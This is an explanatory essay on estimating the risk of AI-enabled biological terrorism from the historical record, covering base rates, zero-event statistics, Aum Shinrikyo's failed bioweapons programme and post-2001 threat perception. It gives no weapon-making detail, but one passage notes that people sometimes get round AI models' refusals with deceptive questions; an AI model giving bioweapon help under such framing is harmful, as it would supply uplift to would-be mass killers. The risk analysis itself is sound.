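# Judging the Threat of AI-Enabled Mass-Casualty Attacks by the Record of Terrorism

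## How the record of terrorism is used to judge a new threat

Most terrorist attacks kill nobody, and very few have killed more than a thousand people. Terrorists have killed far fewer people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons than with guns and bombs. In recent years AI companies, governments and researchers have debated whether AI systems could change this pattern by giving would-be attackers knowledge and practical guidance that used to take years of training to acquire. The debate centres on biological weapons because an infectious disease can keep killing long after the attacker has stopped.

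No one is known to have carried out a mass-casualty attack (an attack meant to kill many people at once) with a biological weapon that AI helped to make. Estimates of the danger therefore have to rely on other evidence, and many people start from the history of terrorism. They argue, roughly, that mass-casualty attacks are rare, and that attempts with CBRN weapons are rarer still and mostly fail or kill few people. They presume that whatever has kept the numbers low, whether difficulty or lack of interest, still does, and conclude that the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe is low unless something has changed.

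Most of the disagreement is about that last clause. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen, writing in West Point's CTC Sentinel (2026), accepts everything before it. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet its chemists made only crude chlorine devices and weak mustard gas. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, and its sarin killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway. Bergen concludes that terrorists could not overcome the barriers to entry, but he thinks AI and synthetic biology may lower them.

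Attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons have been a tiny part of terrorism as a whole. In *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found 565 events worldwide between 1990 and 2020 in which non-state attackers used such weapons. Chemical agents killed 965 people, biological agents killed 19, and radiological and nuclear materials killed none. By 2024, their database had grown to 593 events, according to Binder (2025). *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, a paper on emergency planning, reports that 0.2% of terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019 involved CBRN weapons.

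Some insurgents do try to acquire these weapons. *Breaking taboos*, a study of why they do so, cites 517 cases of pursuit between 1990 and 2017, against 224 cases of use. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, adds that many of the 517 were probably meant to cause destruction on the largest scale. The record therefore reflects a good deal of both failure and indifference, and how AI might change it depends partly on the proportion of each.

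### Base rates and the choice of denominator

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened, per year or per person per year, without regard to the details of the case at hand. To calculate one, an analyst must choose a reference class, which is the set of past events to treat as comparable. The base rate for a biological attack by a small group will differ depending on whether the class is all biological attacks by terrorists, all CBRN attacks, or all attacks of any sort that killed more than a thousand people.

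People use base rates partly because it is easy to write a scenario in which a clever loner gets hold of a pathogen and every step goes right. A base rate shows how often anyone has completed all the steps. People also use base rates because they have little other evidence. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, whereas students of cybersecurity have a huge sample of successes and failures. Unaided expert judgement is a poor substitute. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) notes that two experts on nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions from similar models. Even reference classes may have to come from distant subjects. Righetti had few cases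 to show how long a bioterrorist would persevere, so he checked his estimate against data on dieters, gym members and people who had made New Year's resolutions, while conceding that the comparison has obvious limits.

The best-known base rate in this field comes from Marc Sageman, a former CIA officer who has interviewed hundreds of people accused of jihadist terrorism. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, estimates about 3 new jihadist terrorists per 100 million people a year in Western countries. The Intercept's *Misunderstanding Terrorism* (2017), an article on his earlier book of that name, gives counts that produce a similar rate: 66 plots and 220 perpetrators over ten years, or 22 people a year in a population of about 700 million. Sageman excluded people who had only sent money or given other non-violent support, as well as sting operations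 in which an agent had developed the plot.

The rate also depends on which population is used as the denominator. Dividing the same 22 people by the roughly 25 million Muslims living in those countries gives 88 per 100 million, which is 28 times higher but still under one in a million. The definition of a case matters too. Cato Unbound's *Getting the Threat Right* (2012) counts 192 people in the United States in the decade after September 2001, or 6 per 100,000 American Muslims. That is about 6 per million a year, nearly seven times the rate that Sageman's count implies for Muslims across the West. Much of the gap probably comes from the broader definition, which includes people who supported a jihadist organisation or tried to join one abroad.

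Sageman wanted to warn against mass screening. If a test caught every terrorist and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, applying it to 25 million people would find the 22 terrorists but also flag 250,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in 11,000 of those flagged would be guilty. The low rate of terrorism is therefore enough to rule out mass screening, but it is much less useful for forecasting. A rate of 3 in 100 million still means 22 new attackers every year, and a forecaster needs to know what the most capable of them could do.

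Rose Hadshar (2022), in *How big are risks from non-state actors?*, went further and worked out rates for a range of groups, dividing the yearly average of attacks between 2010 and 2019 by an estimate of each group's size. A selection:

| Group | People in the group | Attacks a year | Attacks per million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Irish nationalists | 434,000 | 24.7 | 57 |
| Northern Irish unionists | 578,000 | 4.6 | 8 |
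| US Muslims who think suicide bombing is sometimes justified | 179,000 | 4.2 | 23 |
| All US Muslims | 2.55 million | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Self-described right-wing people in the UK | 5.77 million | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| US Republicans who think political violence is sometimes justified | 77.4 million | 16.4 | 0.21 |
| Active US environmentalists | 58.5 million | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| The West | 906 million | 274 | 0.3 |
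| The world | 7.34 billion | 10,600 | 1.45 |

Both rows for American Muslims use the same 4.2 attacks a year, but the rates are 1.7 and 23 because Hadshar divides the attacks by a different group of people in each row. She warns against ranking the groups by these figures, since she picked groups she had data for and measured their size with surveys of uneven quality. Her summary gives a spread of around two orders of magnitude, but the highest rate in the table is several thousand times the lowest. Very few people commit violence, even among those who tell pollsters it is sometimes justified.

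For AI, the choice of base rate depends on who will have access to the dangerous tools. Hadshar suggests that if access is concentrated in rich and stable countries, the Western rate of about one attack per 3 million people fits better than the world rate of one per 700,000. The world rate is more than four times the Western rate, before accounting for any difference in weapons.

### Fifty years without an event

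All of these classes contain events to count, but the event that people fear from AI, say a biological attack by a small group that kills thousands, has no clear instance. Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has had no reported deaths. Their rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons whenever n is above 30.

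If the chance of an attack in any year is p, the chance of 50 years in a row without one is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 5.8%, which the rule of three approximates as 3/50, or 6% a year. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of going 50 years without an attack would be less than 5%.

That figure is an upper limit. For a single best guess, forecasters often use a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If an event has occurred S times in T trials, the rule gives a probability of (S + 1)/(T + 2) that it will occur on the next trial. With no attacks in 50 years, the probability of an attack in the next year is 1/52, or 1.9%. The rule assumes that, before any data are counted, every possible annual probability is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an attack and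 one without.

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) found that when Laplace's rule is applied to a period of time, the result depends on how the period is divided into trials. The rule gives a one-in-three chance of an attack in the next half-century if the past half-century counts as one trial, but almost one in two if it counts as 50 one-year trials. Under their corrected formula, which does not depend on the unit of time, the chance of no event in the next t years after T years without one is 1/(1 + t/T). After 50 years without an attack, this gives a 1/51 chance of one in the next year, so the correction barely changes the annual figure. They also caution that the formula still includes the imaginary success. It will overestimate the chance where there is good reason to expect a first event to take a very long time.

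Fifty years without an attack is strong evidence against a true risk of 10% a year, because the chance of such a run would then be about half of one percent. But the record alone cannot separate a risk of 1 in 100 a year from one of 1 in 10,000. The chance of 50 years without an attack is 61% at the higher risk and 99.5% at the lower, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would end up at 38% for the higher and 62% for the lower. Lowering the 95% upper bound on the annual risk to 1 in 100 would take 300 years without an attack, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000.

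The difference between them is large in practice. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the deaths it would cause. For an attack that would kill a million people, an annual risk of 1 in 100 means 10,000 expected deaths a year, and an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 means 100.

Geer (2015), writing about cyberattacks, gives the everyday version of the argument, which is that a disaster would have happened by now if it were very likely, and that every day without one makes it less likely still. The second claim is true, but the effect is small. One more year without a disaster lowers Laplace's estimate from 1/52 to 1/53.

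The estimate depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows this using a dye that radiologists inject before taking images. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye's risk, far above the known risk of the old one. Adding the reasonable assumption that the new dye would resemble the old one lowered that limit to 0.11% and gave a best estimate of 0.022%. Terrorism offers no comparison as close as the old dye. One analyst may use natural epidemics as the comparison and another may use failed weapons programmes. Their estimates will differ, and counting past attacks cannot settle the disagreement.

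A high upper limit is not a cautious estimate either. A newborn daughter of one of the three authors tested positive in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives and, until then, no positives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% with the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate and 5.3% with the authors' best estimate of that rate, so the supposedly conservative number made the danger look smaller. The same could happen with terrorism. If a small group killed thousands with a pathogen next year, an analyst who had assumed a background risk of 6% could put it down to bad luck, while one who had assumed 0.01% would see strong evidence that conditions had changed.

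Even the count of zero is open to argument. NDU Press lists the possible sabotage of the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India, in 1984 among the nearest things to a precedent for CBRN weapons in general. The chemical leak there killed several thousand people. If Bhopal counts as terrorism, the chemical record has one event instead of none, which doubles Laplace's estimate.

### Attempts, success and harm

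A single rate also obscures its causes. Expected deaths per year equal the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the deaths each success causes. (Righetti splits these three factors into six.) The number of attempts depends mainly on intent, meaning a wish to cause a given harm that is strong enough to lead to effort. The chance of success depends on capability, which covers skill, money, materials and persistence.

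Very different combinations of the number of attempts and the chance of success can produce the same historical record. Suppose that in one world 100 groups try each decade, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, while in another a single group tries each decade with a one-in-ten chance. Both worlds would average a tenth of a success per decade, and both would probably have no successful attacks on record after 50 years. If an AI system then raised every group's chance of success to one in five, there would be on average 20 successful attacks a decade in the first world and one every 50 years in the second.

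Those who think attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out can point to the many people who have the skills and never misuse them. According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and biological attacks remain extremely rare. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, told Transformer that the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it, and that most people do not want to do it.

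But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is worried about malicious but otherwise average people, to whom a powerful AI would supply the ability they lack. Trained biologists are the wrong reference class for that worry. A low rate of attacks among PhDs, who are mostly peaceable, shows little about people who already want to kill but have never had the means.

Some would-be killers are well educated. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university, and that more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. Yet they used bombs and aeroplanes. Terrorists tend to prefer what is accessible and reliable. In CTC Sentinel, Bergen observes that the gunman at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed about ten times as many people as the anthrax letters of 2001. An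 AI system that made a biological attack possible for such people might change little unless it also made the attack seem a better option than a rifle.

Of the three factors, AI most directly affects the chance of success. Analysts measure this effect as uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success that an AI system adds to what other tools already give. Righetti considers two kinds of help that would affect this chance, help with laboratory skills and help with planning an attack and avoiding detection. He treats help in identifying dangerous viruses separately because it would affect harm, by making a release more likely to grow into an epidemic. Attempts could also rise if AI made the idea of such attacks more prominent or the attacks themselves easier. Many specialists think that terrorists seldom attempt them partly because they are so hard, and if so, anything that makes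 them easier will also lead more people to try.

Abi Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked: Why are Attacks So Rare?*, concluded that near-term AI might reduce the difficulty of biological attacks less than people fear. She interviewed practitioners with decades of laboratory experience, who gave nine separate factors that keep biological weapons rare. If an attack requires overcoming several obstacles, removing one multiplies the risk without making it large. The record fits her view and Amodei's equally well because, as Batalis notes, there are so few cases that it is hard to tell whether the barrier is knowledge or something else.

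### When the past rate stops applying

Projecting any base rate forward assumes that the conditions that produced it still hold. This stable-rate assumption can fail without any new technology. Sageman's count stopped in 2012. In *The Future of Jihadism in Europe*, Hegghammer (2016) then counted 29 well-documented jihadist plots in Europe in 2015 and 2016, compared with a previous two-year average of 12. The share of serious plots that were carried out also rose, from under a third to about half. Together, these changes imply at least a three-and-a-half-fold increase in attacks carried out. The increase came after more than 5,000 European Muslims had gone to fight in Syria, and it required no new kind of weapon.

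The record of terrorism also reflects the defences in place at the time. RAND credits the American authorities with uncovering most jihadist plots after September 2001 and so keeping the death toll under 100 over 15 years. The low toll is partly due to police work, which drew on hundreds of thousands of tips. A lone attacker who consults an AI system instead of other people may prompt fewer tips, though evidence is needed to establish whether this happens in practice.

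The assumption is a reason to avoid both alarm and complacency. A new tool does not make the old rate worthless, and anyone who says the rate has changed should say which factor changed and by how much. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, take roughly this position. They warn against exaggerating the threat but think the potential for a true mass-casualty event will persist and might grow. People most easily mistake an unfamiliar kind of attack for an improbable one when the record contains no examples of it. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Bergen quotes, warned planners in 1962 against confusing "the unfamiliar with the improbable".

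The discussion so far concerns attacks that might kill thousands or even millions of people. Judging the risk of an extinction-scale attack, one that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects, requires different evidence. Analysts of smaller catastrophes can at least learn from related events, such as conventional attacks that killed thousands and weapons programmes that failed. They can also test whether the sizes of past attacks follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare events are so large that they dominate the total. Extinction has no such related events, and there could be no recorded precedent because nobody would survive to record it. Any living observer would therefore find no extinction in the historical record, however long the record and whatever the risk.

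The rate of terrorist attacks in a population, such as attacks per million Northern Irish nationalists, is also no guide to how many people want to cause human extinction. Hadshar notes that groups such as al-Qaeda and the IRA had political aims they could not achieve if everyone died, and that ideologies in favour of human extinction are rare. Estimating the risk of extinction requires direct evidence about the few people who have wanted it, and biological evidence about whether any pathogen could reach everyone and what would stop it from doing so.

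## Aum Shinrikyo: what one failed weapons programme shows

Most terrorist groups have never seriously tried to get CBRN weapons, so their history is a poor guide to how hard the weapons are to make. Aum Shinrikyo, whose members expected the end of the world, tried for about five years. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive uncovered outside a government. The programme failed, and analysts still disagree about what to learn from it. According to *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a bibliography from the US National Defense University, Aum is cited both by writers who discount the possibility of CBRN attacks and by those who take it seriously.

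### What the cult had and what it did

Shoko Asahara, the cult's founder, had tens of thousands of followers, who donated hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Bergen, the cult set out to recruit the best and brightest in Japan and attracted a number of people with scientific training. Asahara and his senior followers were also willing to kill large numbers of strangers.

From 1990 the cult's scientists tried to produce biological weapons. Members released biological material several times, hoping to kill many people, but these attacks caused no known deaths. The chemical programme was deadlier. In June 1994 the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people; an eighth died years later. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway.

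Some accounts say the subway attack killed a dozen people, but writing about terrorism usually gives 13. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, written in about 1999, gives 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, and Bergen also gives 13 dead. A more complete count is 14, which includes a woman who was left severely disabled by the attack and died in 2020. On either count, the attack injured hundreds of people for every one it killed. Bergen calls such weapons "weapons of mass disruption" because they can spread panic without killing on a large scale.

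### If Aum could not do it, who could?

Bergen takes the low death toll in a crowded, enclosed space as a sign of how high the barriers were. He thinks that, after September 2001, American officials who knew this history might have been more sceptical that al-Qaeda could carry out a large attack with such weapons.

Police and security specialists have often given the researchers Eleanor Marshall and Antonia Juelich a stronger version of this argument, that Aum's failure shows the risk of bioterrorism is exaggerated. The two replied in the online journal War on the Rocks on 20 November 2026, in an article that Ovchinsky (2026) presents in Russian in *ИИ и биотерроризм* ("AI and Bioterrorism"). They fairly summarise the sceptics' reasoning that if any terrorist organisation was well placed to develop a large-scale biological weapon, it was Aum, and that if Aum could not do it, it is hard to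 name a group that could.

The history of state programmes gives the sceptics some support. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, has studied why such programmes run into trouble. Her interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, covers difficulties and failures that even well-funded governments met. Aum's was therefore not the only programme to struggle.

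Still, the argument also assumes that money and science degrees are a good measure of a group's ability to make a biological weapon, and that whatever stopped Aum would stop other groups too, including groups with tools Aum never had.

### How much one failure can show

Aum's failure is weak statistical evidence about how often such programmes succeed. A single failure would be unsurprising even if half of them succeeded. The 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate after one failure is 95%, since a group with a 95% chance of success would still fail one time in twenty. Someone who initially thought success rates of 50% and 1% equally likely would, after seeing one failure, make a modest revision, to about 34% for the 50% rate and 66% for the 1% rate.

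Laplace's rule gives the next comparable group a one-in-three chance of success, but most of that figure comes from the rule's starting assumption. An analyst who knows something about how hard the work is would start with a much lower probability and therefore reach a much lower estimate.

Aum's members released biological material several times, and their repeated failures are strong evidence that the group was doing something wrong, but weak evidence about how hard a biological attack is. If a group had a 50% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts, it would fail at all ten only about once in a thousand. But Aum's attempts were not independent. The same few people worked on them, with much the same knowledge and under the same leader, so a mistake that ruined one attack could easily ruin the rest.

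Failures by many different groups would be stronger evidence. Al-Qaeda also started a biological programme that came to nothing, and adding it to Aum lowers the upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence, from 95% to 78%. Getting the limit below 10% would take 29 separate groups, all failing, and far fewer than that have made a comparable effort. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls the cult a key data point for judging the risk because analysts have so few cases.

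The sceptics have a better argument than the count. If Aum really was the most capable terrorist group of its time, then no other group had a better chance of success, and the many weaker groups matter less. This is reasonable so long as the ranking is right. But Bleek counts only two known efforts of this kind outside governments, and the other one, the anthrax letters of 2001, does not fit a ranking by wealth. The FBI concluded that a single government researcher sent them. His letters killed five people, while Aum is not known to have killed anyone with biological weapons. He had no organisation behind him and nothing like Aum's fortune, but he did have years of experience with the organism he used.

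So the count of failures cannot settle much, and the argument has to rest on why Aum failed.

### Why the biological programme failed

Most of what outsiders know about why the programme failed comes from people who took part. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led a project that lasted several years and included Marc Sageman, whose base rate for jihadist terrorism appears above. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) drew on interviews with and letters from former leaders of the cult, some of whom were on death row. A second edition (2012) added more from insiders about the difficulties they had faced. Until then, according to NTI, most writers had concentrated on the sarin attacks or the cult's strangeness and paid far less attention to the biological work.

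Marshall and Juelich use this study throughout their reply. They accept that Aum faced real scientific obstacles, but they dispute the statement that the cult "had biologists and failed anyway", because they doubt that its biologists knew the right things.

Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had trained in veterinary medicine and started but not finished graduate study in virology, while the cult worked mostly with bacteria and bacterial toxins. He may well have had general laboratory skills, but his education had not given him deep knowledge of the organisms the cult wanted to use, and he struggled to obtain a sufficiently dangerous form of one of them.

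A weapons programme also needs several kinds of scientist and engineer, and one person is unlikely to have all the skills. Endo gave important tasks to members with no training in biology. Other members improvised equipment without the engineering skills to do it well, because they were short of time and afraid of discovery. The cult considered buying a commercial device and expected to wait two months for it, but Asahara told his followers to build one themselves. His personal doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, later recalled that the homemade device broke down repeatedly.

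Marshall and Juelich think how the cult was run made all this worse. Secrecy kept members from expertise that might have helped. The hierarchy gave technical decisions to people who did not know enough to make them. Rivalry distorted members' incentives, and they went ahead with projects that nobody had properly checked.

Al-Qaeda had similar trouble. Its leaders hoped that hiring a specialist would be the quickest, safest and cheapest way to start a biological programme, and they found a microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed. He could advise, but he was not prepared to do any of the laboratory work himself, and nobody else was doing it. He also complained that he lacked money, staff and time.

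This account of a badly run programme is persuasive, but almost any failed project looks badly run in hindsight. Governments have built weapons successfully despite secrecy, rivalry and leaders who did not understand the science, so a list of faults does not show which of them contributed to the failure.

Asahara led both the cult's chemical and biological programmes, and both operated under the same secrecy and hierarchy, yet the chemical programme produced a weapon that killed people. Poor organisation therefore cannot be the whole reason the biological programme failed. Something about the biology, or about the people doing it, must have made a difference.

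When Danzig presented the study, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas people with the right training find chemical work more familiar (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The study concluded that chemical weapons were the more accessible option for terrorists. This could mean that biological weapons are harder for anybody, which would support the sceptics. It could also mean that Aum happened to have suitable chemists and an unsuitable biologist, Endo, which would support Marshall and Juelich. The cult's history cannot show what a better-qualified person would have done in Endo's place.

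The testimony also warrants some caution. The witnesses were describing events from more than 15 years earlier, and a former member might have preferred to blame Asahara, a rival or a faulty machine. Japan executed Asahara, Endo and Nakagawa in 2018, so nobody can question them further.

### What AI advice could and could not fix

Missing knowledge is the cause of failure that AI could most plausibly remove. A cult with one half-trained virologist could consult a system that also has broad knowledge of bacteriology, engineering and statistics. Marshall and Juelich point to tests in which leading language models did better than human experts at recalling rare biological knowledge, troubleshooting virology protocols and correcting deliberate errors in protocols. Models can also operate specialised tools for a user. In one legitimate project, Anthropic's model Claude needed just five plain-language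 prompts from a researcher to use 12 biological design programs in a search for molecules that bind to scorpion toxins. Seventeen of its candidates worked in the laboratory.

Aum was short of expertise, which matters for judging the threat from AI. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on an online forum, separates weapons that are expensive mainly because of the skill they require from those that are expensive because of their materials. Nuclear weapons are the second kind, since advice cannot replace an enrichment plant. The essay puts biological weapons in the first category and uses Aum as its example of a determined group with persistent technical problems.

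Hands-on skill is harder to judge. Specialists call it tacit knowledge because people learn it through practice and find it hard to write down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards it as crucial to making biological weapons, and if she is right, a cult with excellent written advice might still fail in the laboratory. Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues disagree in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, and they argue that the simplest kinds of misuse would require only basic laboratory skills and that biosecurity professionals may therefore be relying too much on attackers' inexperience.

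Aum's failure is consistent with either view. Endo had some laboratory training and failed, which suggests that basic skills were not enough for his plan. But the plan was ambitious and involved organisms he did not know well, so someone with a simpler plan might need less skill. Experiments that compare novices doing laboratory work with and without AI would be much better evidence than a cult from the 1990s. Marshall and Juelich complain that the existing studies are few and small, and that they rarely show how a model's test scores carry over into practical work. These are fair reasons not to be reassured by the studies, but also not to assume that a model with high scores would have enabled Endo to succeed.

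How much an AI system eases the problem of secrecy depends on which system a group uses and who is watching it. Aum could not consult outside specialists without risking that one would go to the police, and a chatbot would have given it another source of advice. But the companies that run the best-known models train them to refuse such requests, though Bergen notes that people can sometimes get round these safeguards with deceptive questions.

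Advice seems unlikely to have cured Asahara's impatience. A good adviser would presumably have told him to wait two months for equipment that worked. He might have listened to an AI system, since it would not have been competing with anyone for promotion, but he believed in his own divine authority and his followers were afraid to contradict him. An AI system cannot overrule a leader, and it cannot correct a false report if the members asking for its help have reasons to hide their failures from one another.

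Marshall and Juelich are more worried about this than the Aum case alone would justify. They draw on Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who described special units that used AI to spread knowledge through the organisation, though not for work on weapons of mass destruction. The interviews are evidence that a violent group can organise itself around AI, but not that a group like Aum, with a leader like Asahara, would do so.

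A smaller group might avoid the rivalry and chain of command that Marshall and Juelich blame for Aum's failure. Aum needed many people partly because no one member knew enough. If an AI system could supply some of the missing expertise, two or three people might attempt what once took a department, and they would have less to hide. But they would also have much less money, fewer people to do the work, and no other colleagues to notice their mistakes. Aum's history does not show whether they would be better off overall.

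Another doubt, raised by Olvera, is that AI may not make biology more attractive relative to other weapons, because it also makes attacks with bombs, chemical weapons and computers easier to plan. Aum's history lends her point some support, because the cult pursued both biological and chemical weapons but did its killing with the chemical ones. She allows that robotics and automated laboratories could lower the competence an attacker needs. That would directly address the shortage of practical skill, which advice cannot do.

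### The failure as evidence of intent

Aum's programme is evidence that a private group will spend a fortune and several years trying to kill huge numbers of strangers with disease. The sceptical argument overlooks this by treating the programme only as a failure. Before the 1990s an analyst could reasonably have doubted that any group would make such an attempt, but that doubt is now much harder to maintain. Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult, which kept going for years. Its record is direct evidence of how long a would-be attacker persists without success, something Righetti had to check against data on dieters. However, a wealthy organisation with a charismatic leader is probably a poor guide to how long a lone attacker with little money would persist.

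The two kinds of evidence move a risk estimate in opposite directions. Suppose that before hearing of Aum, an analyst expected a group with such aims and resources to appear once a century and have a 10% chance of success, which implies one successful attack every 1,000 years. After studying Aum, the analyst might decide that such groups appear every 30 years but have only a 5% chance of success, which implies one successful attack every 600 years. The estimated risk has risen, even though the only group in the record failed and the analyst has halved the chance of success. With other starting beliefs, the estimate could instead fall.

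One case is weak evidence of how common such groups are. The chance of seeing exactly one in 35 years would be about 11% if they appeared once a decade on average, and about 25% if they appeared once a century. The lower rate fits the record somewhat better, but the higher one remains quite possible, and it would mean ten times as many attempts and ten times the expected deaths.

Both figures also assume that intent like Aum's doesn't depend on how easy the weapons are to make. That was nearly true of Aum itself, which persisted when the work was going badly. Its history is a reasonable guide to how a determined group behaves, but we can't infer from it how many less determined groups would start if AI made the work easier.

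## Fear of weapons of mass destruction after September 2001

In the summer of 2001, senior American officials paid too little attention to al-Qaeda. By the winter they feared that it would attack with weapons of mass destruction, their usual term for CBRN weapons. Al-Qaeda's ability to make such weapons can't have changed much in a few months, but officials now judged the threat differently. Psychologists have studied how people mistakenly underestimate and overestimate threats.

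### From neglect to alarm

During the spring and summer of 2001, the CIA repeatedly sent the Bush administration secret warnings that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack, possibly inside the United States. Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel that senior officials discounted the danger because they were preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq and did not believe that a group without a state behind it could be a serious threat. That preoccupation continued after the attacks, when Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, immediately pushed for strikes on countries such as Iraq.

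Events in the autumn of 2001 gave officials reasons to worry about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In October, letters containing anthrax and the words "Death to America" reached journalists and members of Congress. The FBI had not yet traced the letters to a government researcher, so terrorists appeared to be using such weapons on American soil already. The CIA also discovered that Osama bin Laden had met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a nuclear scientist whom Pakistan had dismissed for his militant views. Bin Laden claimed to have material for a nuclear bomb, and Mahmood showed him a sketch of how to build one. In November, bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Vice President Dick Cheney began to travel with a full biohazard suit.

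These fears were reasonable. A meeting with a nuclear scientist is good evidence of intent but poor evidence of capability because, as Bergen points out, having a sketch of a bomb is very different from being able to build one. He thinks bin Laden's boast was almost certainly false and that al-Qaeda had probably bought radioactive waste.

The alarm contributed to the decision to invade Iraq in March 2003. The administration believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. Bergen traces this belief to false claims by defectors and faulty assumptions by policymakers. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members.

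The war also helped create the alliance it was supposed to prevent. Some of Saddam's former officials joined members of al-Qaeda to form al-Qaeda in Iraq, which set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that the explosions killed people but the chlorine did not. The group's successor, the Islamic State, used chlorine devices dozens of times before it moved on to its weak mustard gas. Militants in Britain, Germany and India tried to make the poison ricin or collected the ingredients for it, but none used it.

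Bergen calls this a history of hype, and the outcome mostly supports him. The low death toll partly reflects the response to the threat, because American forces worked hard to secure chlorine supplies and to kill or capture the bombers. But those efforts don't explain why the attacks that did take place failed as chemical attacks.

### Why vivid threats seem likely

Most of the relevant experiments used students or ordinary consumers. Officials probably share the habits of judgement these experiments found, but the experiments cannot show why a president went to war.

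The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied what makes people see a hazard as risky. They asked members of the League of Women Voters, students and others to rate 30 activities and technologies for overall risk and for qualities such as how familiar, voluntary or controllable they were. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' judgements of risk almost perfectly from a few of the other ratings, chiefly how much dread a hazard inspired and how likely an accident was to be fatal. Both groups ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, while a panel of experts ranked it 20th. X-rays also involve radiation, but people found them familiar and dreaded them far less. A CBRN attack is unfamiliar, involuntary, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, so it resembles nuclear power in almost every respect that mattered in these ratings.

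Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argued in *Availability*, from a series of experiments, that people also judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Listeners who had to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Of the 99 listeners who instead had to say whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

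People similarly misjudge the causes of death. The online essay *Availability* describes a 1978 study in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease and that murder was more common than suicide. Disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, and there were twice as many suicides as murders. People probably overestimated murder because they hear more about it. After September 2001, people could easily picture a terrorist attack. How easily people recall examples doesn't explain as well why officials feared chemical and biological attacks in particular, because there had been so few, although the anthrax letters were a recent and vivid example.

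The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a further error, which he called probability neglect. When an outcome provokes strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of a $20 penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, they would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. The increase in probability raised the amount they would pay 18-fold for the penalty, but by less than half for the shock.

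Cheney's reaction to the Mahmood meeting looks like an example. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty. A 1% chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, which is more than enough to justify a great deal of effort. But treating the attack as certain makes the threat look a hundred times worse, and could seem to justify almost anything.

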